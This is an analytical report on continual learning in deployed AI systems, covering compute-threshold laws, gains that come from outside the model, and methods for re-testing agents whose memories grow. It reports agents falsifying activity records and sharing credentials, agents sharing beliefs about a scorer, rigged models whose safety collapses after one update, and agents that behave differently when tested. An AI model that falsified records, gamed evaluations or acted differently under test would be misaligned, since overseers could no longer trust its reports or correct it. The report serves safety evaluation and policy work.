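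The size of the cache supports Patel's argument against letting it grow. An agent that handles a million tokens each working day would accumulate about 125 million in six months, some 60 times as many as fit in the largest context windows that Transformer describes. For the freight company's model, a cache of that many tokens would take up 16 terabytes, a thousand times as much as the weights. But the agent doesn't have to keep every token. It can write notes instead, and Patel's argument doesn't rule that out.

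In experiments so far, context and notes have worked better than weight updates for facts. Tandon's model lost the pass-key, and SEAL needed hours of practice to answer fewer than half the questions about passages that the model could have just read. For skills that take long practice, weight updates did better in most of the mathematics comparisons. Patel concedes that nobody yet knows whether a model trained on many short tasks can learn a long and unfamiliar job within one session. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be satisfactorily solved in 2026, but the products available by late November fell well short of that.

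In this table, "deduced" marks an entry that follows from how the method works and not from a published test of the check.

| Way of learning | Chip monitor | Hash of the original weight file | Reading what the system stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cache | Probably an alarm during training, none in use (deduced) | No change | Numbers only |
| Test-time training | Uncertain, because the backward pass is partial (deduced) | No change unless the operator saves the new weights (deduced) | Numbers only |
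| SEAL's self-written lessons | Perhaps a very brief alarm (deduced) | No change if the adapter is a separate file | Readable, if the operator keeps the lists |
| Direct edits by the model | Probably no alarm (deduced) | Changes when the model saves the edit | The editing code, if the operator keeps it (deduced) |

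## Laws that count training compute

A regulator needs a legal reason to ask about a new skill, even if the skill sets off a chip monitor or changes a file's hash. In the EU, California and New York, that reason depends largely on how much compute the developer used to train the model. The laws therefore treat a weight update differently from a folder of notes that gives a system the same skill.

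### What goes into the EU's total

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those that match the most advanced models. Under *Article 51* (the European Commission's official copy, as of 27 July 2026), a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, regardless of its training compute. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of a model above this threshold can argue that the model is an exception.

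In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the forward passes that generate private training data. If a model writes 100 solutions and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute used to write all 100 counts. Developers can leave out safety tests and experiments that only informed their staff. They can also leave out the training of separate reward models, which score a model's attempts, and of a larger "teacher" model that the new model learns to imitate. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%.

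A model's compute total can keep growing after release, because the guidelines count all of the developer's later work on the model as part of the same lifecycle, which starts with the large initial training run. A developer whose model begins below 10²⁵ FLOP must track the model's compute and notify the Commission if later training takes the total over that threshold.

### The one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model usually avoids these duties. Under the guidelines, it becomes the legal provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The limit is relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. A company that exceeds the limit still only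 has to document its own changes and new data, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties.

Suppose the developer of the freight company's 8-billion-parameter model trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual 6NT estimate, that took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the limit for a modification is 2.4 × 10²³. The freight company's adapter took about 10¹⁷. To reach the limit, the company would have to use 2.4 million times as much compute, and its bill for chip time would rise from 20 cents to about $500,000.

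If a company starts with a systemic-risk model and can't find out or estimate that model's training compute, the limit is higher, at a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 33 million times the compute for the freight company's adapter, and would cost around $7 million.

Learning without a weight update probably doesn't count at all.

| What someone did | Compute (FLOP) | What would probably count |
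|---|---|---|
| Trained the freight company's adapter | 10¹⁷ | All of it |
| Had DeepSeek's model write 48 mathematics lessons | 5 × 10¹⁷ to 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | Nothing |
| Ran 1,200 agents that shared a message board | 1.2 × 10²¹, on assumed figures | Nothing |

This is an inference from the definitions. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and written lessons update no parameters. The definition for a systemic-risk model is broader, but the Act describes activities that improve the model before deployment, which wouldn't include notes that a customer's agent writes after deployment.

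The message board is a stranger case because OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The guidelines exclude evaluations on the grounds that they are purely diagnostic and don't improve a model's capabilities, but these agents picked up useful information and tools during the test. If OpenAI later trained a model on their messages, the compute that produced those messages could count toward training compute, because the messages would be private training data.

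The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It expects few modifications to exceed the one-third threshold at present, and says the rule is mainly meant for future ones.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The law's duties apply to developers who have used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves, so the freight company would be exempt.

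An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate test for modified models. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, the bill would have covered a fine-tune of an already covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold was about nine times the highest figure under the EU's fallback rule, so the bill too would have excluded nearly all fine-tuning.

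New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law in many respects, including its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### Duties that could reach learning in use

Training compute mostly determines which developers the laws cover, but some of the duties they impose also apply to skills that took no training compute. In the EU, the provider of a systemic-risk model has to test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission lists both the development and the use of a model as possible sources of risk, and providers have to assess the risks from both continuously.

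An agent built on such a model might learn to break into computers and keep the techniques in a customer's files. The model's developer would arguably have to consider this kind of learning in its risk assessment, but it may not know about the particular case, because the customer holds the files and the developer may keep few logs. If the model is below the threshold and the Commission hasn't designated it, the developer has none of these extra duties, however much the agent learns.

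Incident reports could reveal a skill that a model gets from notes as easily as one stored in its weights, but only after something has gone wrong. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, but it also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The falsified activity records in the July incident might qualify, depending on how much risk they showed.

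California also requires its largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This duty seems to fit the message board better than the EU's rules, since most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model inside OpenAI. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that have not yet reached the market. But under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its initial training, so it isn't clear how far the EU's duties would extend to a test like OpenAI's.

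The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now also evaluate models and restrict access to them, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

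### A cheap first filter

Pistillo and colleagues defend using compute thresholds to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, while there is still time to plan tests and security. An inspector can check the figure afterwards, because cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Compute is also easier to compare between companies than the quality of their data or algorithms, and a developer can't cut it drastically without making a weaker model.

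A threshold also exempts most small developers without the regulator having to test their models. At the chip speed and price assumed for the freight company, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $21 million and 10²⁶ about $210 million. Few universities or start-ups can spend that much on one model.

Pistillo's team acknowledges that compute thresholds have weaknesses. Fine-tuning and other later improvements can add a lot of capability for little compute, and a small model that specialises in biology could be dangerous well below any threshold. A developer might also avoid a threshold by counting its compute in a way that keeps the total under the limit, combining the outputs of several models that are each below it, or moving its work to a country with weaker rules. The team therefore wants a threshold to trigger further scrutiny and wants there to be a way to update it.

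The EU's threshold may already need updating. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to revise it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so, and the legal text from July still sets it at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

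Another idea is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. There is no agreed way to calculate it. It also wouldn't count what an AI learns by writing notes, because that uses no training compute, so there is nothing to adjust.

### What the total misses

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training (the initial training) accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, and more compute reliably produced a stronger model. In an article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that this relationship is breaking down.

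Its first criticism is that some kinds of training achieve far more per FLOP than others. OpenAI's o1 model probably started from GPT-4o and received extra training in reasoning. Its score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI guesses that this training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The training doesn't explain all of the improvement, because o1 also reasoned for longer on each question. But in a similar case, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 10% to 71% on the AIME mathematics competition, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

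These examples are a serious problem for the one-third rule, because the training in both cases would have stayed below the limit if a company had done it on someone else's model. In a more extreme case, ReTool's mathematics training more than doubled Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 with about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is only 0.2% of the original compute if Qwen's developer trained the model on 18 trillion tokens. Large changes in at least some abilities therefore happen far below a third of the original compute, the level above which the Commission expects a significant change.

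Epoch AI also criticises the laws for leaving out some of the compute that goes into a model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Under the EU's guidelines, a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could stay below the threshold even if its teacher was trained with 10²⁶. The EU does count the compute used to generate private data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 was about a quarter of pre-training compute. But it leaves out reward models, even though the quality of their feedback affects what a model learns.

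Epoch AI's third point comes closest to the problem of learning in use. What people can do with a model also depends on the software around it and on how much inference they pay for. Claude Code, for example, makes Claude a much better programmer by giving it tools, with no extra training compute.

Epoch AI still favours keeping thresholds. It expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most compute, so a threshold can still help select models for testing. It recommends better measures of compute, more evaluations, and rules for particular uses of AI or for whole organisations.

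### Gains outside the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, develop Epoch AI's third point into a broader criticism of rules that focus on the model. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in where legal duties fall. They use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from pre-training or the standard training that follows it.

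Inference gain is the improvement a model gets from using more compute to answer each question. With one such technique, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This matters for safety because developers can restrict access to their own best models, but can't control an open model once people have downloaded it. If extra inference makes an open model perform as well as a restricted one, someone who wants to cause harm can use the open model instead.

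Systems gain comes from better tools, prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning for a narrow task. Google's Big Sleep, a model with a debugger and a code browser, was the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for a hacking campaign. Notes and skill libraries are also sources of systems gain. The paper treats continual learning separately, as a future source of gains, though it mostly uses the term for models whose weights keep changing.

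Asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws or classified data on pathogens, so the developer can hardly test for it. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would, but few organisations hold assets like these.

All three gains weaken pre-release checks in the same way. The developer tests its model with the tools and budget it has, and chooses safeguards to match the results. A customer may then build a better system that can do things the tests didn't reveal. On the physics puzzles, for example, a tester who gave Claude no skill bank would have badly underestimated what a customer with one could achieve. A developer can guard its weights, but anyone can copy a scaffold or a set of notes once it is published.

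### Rules for systems, organisations and agents

Goemans and colleagues want developers to test what someone with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, because it is becoming too hard to find the most a model could ever do. Developers could also forecast improvements and keep testing models after release. Forecasts look most promising for inference, where researchers have found regular patterns, and least promising for secret assets.

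The paper also proposes rules for systems that other companies build on a model. A company whose coding assistant is much more capable than the underlying model would test for risks itself, since it knows its system best. Most applications don't advance the state of the art, so the hard part is finding the few that do. The EU took a step in this direction with a 2026 amendment that, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, made the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of certain systems built on general-purpose models, with powers to demand information and carry out inspections. Its inspectors could ask to see a system's stored notes as well as its weights.

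Another approach is to regulate the organisation by requiring safety committees, internal reporting channels or even a licence. This could address some of what went wrong at OpenAI, where early warnings didn't reach the right people. Goemans and colleagues warn that such rules can become box-ticking and favour large, established companies. The rules also do little about open models that anyone can run.

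Rules for agents would cover what they may access, how they identify themselves and how they communicate. If each agent had carried a unique ID, Hugging Face might have learned a week earlier whose agents were attacking it. But the ID would have to be hard to remove, because agents that falsified their own records might also have tried to hide their identity. The paper gives more immediate priority to testing agents in groups, since tests of a single agent can't show how several might collude.

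### Watching inference in the cloud

If more capability comes from inference, the companies that rent out the chips might be able to notice dangerous use. Goemans and colleagues describe three ways to do this but have doubts about all three.

A host could verify its customers' identities, as banks do. The paper cites an objection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that such checks conflict with other rules, including privacy rules. The checks would also not reveal what a customer's agent has learned, though they would help an investigator find the customer later.

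The host could instead examine the content of the work. When it serves the model itself, it could run an automatic filter on selected customers and keep logs only when the filter detects, with fairly high confidence, a specific kind of misuse, such as work on dangerous pathogens. This is harder if the customer rents bare hardware and runs its own model. The host would probably need advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, so that software could check the content without exposing it. Even then, the researchers question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal and affordable.

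The last option is to look for unusual amounts or patterns of inference. This could only work for misuse that needs a lot of compute, such as searching large bodies of code for security flaws. Even such a search might not stand out, and it may become harder to detect as ordinary customers use more inference. Classifiers that distinguish training from inference wouldn't help much either, since all of the work is inference.

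Notes could make misuse even harder to notice. Voyager's library reduced the prompting it needed for new tasks in Minecraft, and a hacking agent with a good store of techniques might likewise need less compute for each attack. A host that looks for spikes in compute use could then miss agents that have already learned such techniques, even if it notices those still exploring.

Goemans and colleagues think the methods are most promising in combination. Suppose a host has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are misusing a model, and its content filter wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. The filter then raises about 100 false alarms. If the host inspects a flagged customer's logs only when that customer's inference use has also jumped, and 5% of the wrongly flagged customers show such a jump, it investigates about five innocent customers. But it will also miss any of the ten misusers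 whose compute use looks normal. The calculation assumes that the two signals are unrelated among innocent customers, but a legitimate security company might well set off both. They therefore add an exception for verified customers whose work explains the pattern.

### How much the base model still matters

Goemans and colleagues respond to two objections, one being that their alternatives are premature and would spread regulators' limited resources over a patchwork of untested rules. They concede that some of the proposals aren't ready and that some obstacles may be insurmountable, but they would rather prepare now than wait until rules for models have clearly failed.

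The other objection is that scaffolds and extra inference can improve a weak model only to a limited extent. Many of the best-known examples of systems gain, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If that pattern holds, a regulator that controls the strongest models still controls most of the danger. Goemans and colleagues agree that the base model matters and want their proposals to supplement rules for models. But they argue that as widely available models improve, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models.

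Experiments support both sides. Voyager did far worse when a weaker model wrote its code, but on the physics puzzles the right skill bank greatly improved even a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Physics puzzles are very different from cyberattacks, though, and Goemans and colleagues call for research on how far improvements outside the model can push systems past dangerous levels of capability.

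## Testing a deployed system again as its memory grows

Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep testing models after release. This is hardest for a system that learns while people use it, because each customer's copy may have changed differently since the last test.

### A test result with a half-life

Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Fazl Barez, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that learning in deployment breaks this sequence, because people no longer use the model that was evaluated. Barez gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Users occasionally push back when it refuses a request, and some have a good reason for asking. Over thousands of conversations,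 the assistant learns to refuse less often, without anyone attacking it. Barez says the original evaluation has a half-life, because it becomes less reliable as the model changes.

Barez considers only weight updates, leaving out memory and document retrieval because a harmful document, unlike a harmful pattern in the weights, is easy to delete. But an operator will delete a note only after noticing that it does harm, and in recent experiments ordinary notes made agents less safe.

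### Harmless practice and less safe agents

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models with frozen weights. The agents practised on harmless website and household tasks and saved lessons from them. One set of experiments used Ouyang's ReasoningBank for this. The team then gave the agents harmful tasks. This table covers the ones in a web browser.

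| Model | Carried out with no memory (%) | With lessons from harmless tasks (%) | With filler text of the same length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The filler was extra detail in the agent's instructions, and it had little effect, so the cause was the content of the lessons and not the longer prompt. Zhao and colleagues think agents became more ready to act because the lessons explain how to finish a task but rarely when to refuse one.

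Some of the change may come from greater competence, though. In a minority of the cases that turned unsafe, the lessons mainly corrected formatting errors that had stopped the agent from finishing, so the agent may have been just as likely to attempt harm before. Claude had the highest share of these, at 39% of its cases on the household test.

When the team added lessons from harmful tasks that the agent had refused, unsafe actions rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

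The timing of retests matters because safety can decline early or late. Zhao's team tested the household agents every 20 steps and found that most of the damage came early and that no model recovered. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that in a service scenario, safety held steady as memory grew, then collapsed at round 60. A tester who waited until round 100 to retest would have found the collapse 40 rounds late.

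*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each learning agent with a twin that could not learn. Both worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to emails, calendars, and financial and health records. The learning agent first did five ordinary tasks, during which it could change its instructions, memory or tools. The team then switched learning off and gave both agents five safety tests, each of which an agent could complete safely.

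The learning agents completed 47.2% of these tests and their twins completed 35.7%. The learning agents behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the tests. The twins never did, because the team's software searched for tests in which the twin would behave safely and the learning agent would not. Across all the candidate tests, the learning agents behaved unsafely in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins in 833 (24%). Even this gap is probably too wide, since the software kept revising the candidates to find such differences.

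Agents that could change their tools failed most often. One wrote a tool that removed private details only when the agent asked it to.

### A profile, a sandbox and a forecast

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose to evaluate the path a system takes as it learns. They can't do this directly from the system's internal state, which is huge and differs in form between systems, so they use a much shorter description called the behavioural profile. It covers capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing or telling the truth). Psychologists similarly describe people by stable traits rather than by their genes and life history.

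The freight company's agent might at first get 45% of bookings right and refuse 95% of requests to falsify a customs form. If it later scores 73% and 80% on the same tests, it has become more useful but less safe. A profile leaves out individual facts and permissions, so it would not show, for example, the login details that OpenAI's agents shared in July.

Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long histories in a sandbox cut off from real customers. They could script the tasks, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would pause each copy's learning and measure its profile. The results would show which profiles the system can develop and how often it develops each one.

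The sandbox would also supply data for training a monitor to forecast change. Each training example would pair a system's state and its next experiences with the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. After deployment, the monitor would estimate, for example, the chance that an agent's refusal rate will fall below 90% within 200 tasks. It should also raise an alarm when its forecasts become unreliable or when the inputs look like an attack. Pacchiardi and colleagues point to work by Bigelow and others that predicts a model's behaviour within one session, but they have not tried a monitor on months of memory.

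A sandbox may not produce realistic memories. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Alex Mallen's argument that evaluators could invent a memory store as large as a real one but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of work. Testing copies of real stores avoids this problem but only reveals what has already happened. Repeated audits would also take a lot of resources, according to the post.

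### Small differences and unseen destinations

Forecasting relies on similar systems developing in similar ways. In a chaotic system they don't, because a small initial difference δ₀ grows exponentially:

δ(n) ≈ δ₀e^(λn)

where n counts tasks here and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. If differences between two freight agents doubled every 20 tasks, measuring the starting state ten times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 66 tasks. Weather forecasters face the same problem even though they know the equations well.

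A learning system may also have several attractors, which are patterns it settles into and doesn't easily leave. An agent's notes can produce attractors because the notes it retrieves influence the ones it writes next. For example, every freight agent in the sandbox might settle into checking customs forms twice, while a customer's agent with impatient users learns to skip the check. Evaluators won't see the second pattern if no sandbox history resembles that customer's. An attacker could search for histories that lead to patterns the evaluators missed.

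Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both problems plausible for today's systems but haven't measured either. One pair of diverging agents is enough to show sensitivity, and one new pattern is enough to show that the map was incomplete, but no number of runs without such an example can rule out either problem. In Zhao's experiments all seven models became less safe, so some averages may be predictable even if individual agents are not.

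Developers could choose designs that are easier to forecast, such as update rules that make systems with different histories more alike over time. They could also cap how much a system learns before its next test, or install a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when forecasts fail. All of these options reduce the benefit of learning, and Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that developers may not adopt them voluntarily.

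### Memory on, memory off

An operator can find out where an existing gain came from by testing the system, without a forecast. The freight company could give its agent the same 200 test bookings before the agent has any memory, after 100 real tasks, after 1,000, and then once more with the memory removed. It should run each test on a copy of the agent that can read from memory but not write to it, so that the agent can't learn from the test.

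The invented scores below describe two agents that perform equally well until the tester removes their memory. The last row shows an extra check, in which the tester puts the new memory into a saved copy of the original system.

| Test run | Agent A (% correct) | Agent B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory empty, at the start | 45 | 45 |
| After 100 tasks, memory on | 58 | 58 |
| After 1,000 tasks, memory on | 73 | 73 |
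| After 1,000 tasks, memory removed | 46 | 66 |
| Original system with the 1,000-task memory | 72 | 50 |

Each agent gained 28 points. The tester can divide the gain like this:

total gain = (memory on − memory removed) + (memory removed − start)

The store accounts for 27 of Agent A's gain of 28, but only 7 of Agent B's gain of 28. The other 21 may have come from the provider updating the weights or switching to a newer model, from someone changing the system prompt or adding a tool, or from a second store that the tester didn't remove. Checking the weight file's hash would be a sensible next step.

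The last row helps when the effect of one change depends on another. Agent B's new memory alone adds 5 points to the original system, and the other changes alone add 21. Together they add 28, so 2 of those points appear only when the agent has both.

With 200 bookings per run, chance alone could produce a gap of about 10 points between two independent runs. Agent A's drop of 27 points is clearly larger than that, but Agent B's drop of 7 could be luck, and its 2-point combined effect certainly could be. To tell, the company would need more bookings or several attempts at each. It should also include requests the agent should refuse, since an agent can get better at bookings while it gets worse at refusing.

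At 50,000 tokens per task, roughly what Ouyang's agent used, all five runs would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on an 8-billion-parameter model. That is eight times the compute for the freight company's adapter. At the slower speed of text generation, the runs would cost around $7. A provider with 10,000 customers would pay about $70,000 for each round of tests.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison of this kind, using stores deliberately filled with a mixture of correct and misleading entries. On questions about subjects such as health and finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 67.0% of the time with the store and 27.3% without it, so deleting the memory would have helped. On tasks that used email, shopping and other tools, deleting it would have made hardly any difference. Qwen3-32B failed 77.1% of the time with the store and 78.3% without it.

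Their results also show why the questions must stay the same from round to round. Each of the three rounds used new questions, and Qwen3-32B's failure rate on the first kind of task rose from 50.5% to 71.7% between the first two rounds even when it had no memory. A tester who saw only the scores might have blamed that rise on learning.

### Saved copies, logs and the origin of each note

If the freight company saves a copy of the store after every task, it can find out when the agent's behavior changed. Suppose the agent refuses nearly all fraudulent requests after 100 tasks but few after 1,000. The tester tries the copy from task 550, then the one halfway through whichever half contains the change, and keeps halving the range. About ten tests narrow 900 tasks down to one. This works for a sudden and lasting change, like the collapse at round 60, but a gradual decline can't be traced to a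 single task.

A provenance record identifies where a note came from, including the task, the user or web page behind it, and any earlier notes the agent combined to write it. The activity log shows whether the agent retrieved the note before it failed. The tester can then delete that one note from a copy of the agent and run the test again. Das and colleagues explain that testers can trace a failure to a single item only by comparing agents that differ in that item alone. Their own comparison of twins can trace a failure only to the learning process as a whole. Deleting one note can still mislead the tester if several notes contain the same lesson, because the agent will behave the same way without it.

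Text takes little storage. If an agent saves three 100-word lessons per task, 1,000 tasks produce about 2 megabytes. Saving a full copy of the memory after every task would add up to nearly a gigabyte, while saving only the changes would take little more space than the memory itself. The complete text of the agent's work, at 50,000 tokens per task, would take about 200 megabytes, or 2 terabytes for 10,000 customers with the same usage.

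Even so, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that it would be impractical for a bank to keep and process a record of every step its agents take. They give no storage figures, but the calculations above suggest that storing the records would be less of a problem than processing them. The records are also spread among companies that don't share them.

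Reading takes much more time. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 20 hours for the 3,000 lessons and about 2,500 hours for the full log. Software can do a first pass, but Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's filters for policy violations added 23% to computing costs. They report that this fell to about 1% when the company began with a light check and used the expensive analysis only for suspicious cases. People still have to judge what the software flags. In computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, 71% of staff report burnout. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording less detail and watching high-risk uses more closely, but a less detailed log may lack a retrieval that a tester needs.

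Saved copies raise a privacy problem because they keep data that a customer has since deleted. The operator has to decide in advance who may read them and when to destroy them. A customer could instead run the tests itself and give an auditor only the scores and a hash of each copy. The auditor would then have to trust that the customer ran the tests properly.

### Two models that differ only after an update

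*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of black-box testing before a model's weights change can guarantee how it will behave afterwards. In black-box tests, the tester sees only inputs and outputs.

The proof uses the fact that different weights can produce the same answers. Take two layers that multiply an input by W₁ and then by W₂. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because A⁻¹A cancels:

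W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x

But training adjusts each layer by an amount that depends on the other layer, so the two versions can react very differently to the same update.

With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose one model has weights 1 and 1 and another has weights 10 and 0.1, so both multiply their input by 1. If one training step increases each weight by 0.1 times the other, the first model's weights become 1.1 and 1.1, and it now multiplies its input by 1.21. The second model's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and it multiplies its input by about 11. Bakman and colleagues show that, in a large enough network, someone can choose A so that one ordinary update makes the model give a forbidden answer that they chose.

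They also used a different method to train language models to behave this way. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave safe responses to 95% of one set of harmful requests, close to the normal version's 98%. After one training step on 32 harmless examples, it gave safe responses to 9%, while the normal version stayed at 97%.

The team built these models to fail and doesn't claim that ordinary training produces them. The theorem also doesn't rule out testing a model after each update or trying an update in a sandbox first. But the sandbox would need the right kind of data. When the single step used school mathematics problems, the rigged Llama model still gave safe responses to 92% of the requests, so an evaluator who tried only that update would probably have passed it.

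The proof is about weights, so it doesn't apply directly to a frozen model with a growing memory store. An operator can test that system with its actual notes before letting it use them. A test with an empty store reveals little about notes the system hasn't written yet.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these tests rely on the system behaving as it would in normal work. Barez describes a scenario in which a model learns to recognise the formal questions and systematic probing of an evaluation and becomes more cautious when it sees them, but he offers no measurement of this. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly worry that a system that recognises it is in a sandbox might avoid exploring things it would try elsewhere.

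Memory could make the problem worse, because an agent that works out what a test looks like can write it down for later. OpenAI's agents used their message board to share beliefs about how the scorer worked. Turning off memory writes during a test prevents new notes like these, and a tester can search the memory for old ones. If the weights update during use, the developer has to pause those updates during tests too, or the model may learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

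The tester can also make the test look like ordinary work by using requests from the activity log. The tester can then compare the agent's answers with what it did for real customers. If the freight agent refuses to fill in any false customs forms in the test, but the log shows that it filled in several last month, the test score is misleading. This comparison can't help with a dangerous request that no customer has made yet.

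Another option is to read the agent's written reasoning. Das and colleagues trained a monitor to find unsafe plans in the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. For agents that had changed their tools or skills, it caught only 55%, because the reasoning could look harmless when the fault was in the tool's code.

Barez would like to inspect the mechanisms inside the model that produce refusals and check that they survive each update. The tools for this don't exist yet. Even if they did, they could fail to detect a problem in a frozen model whose notes had made it less safe, because its weights would be the same ones the evaluators approved.
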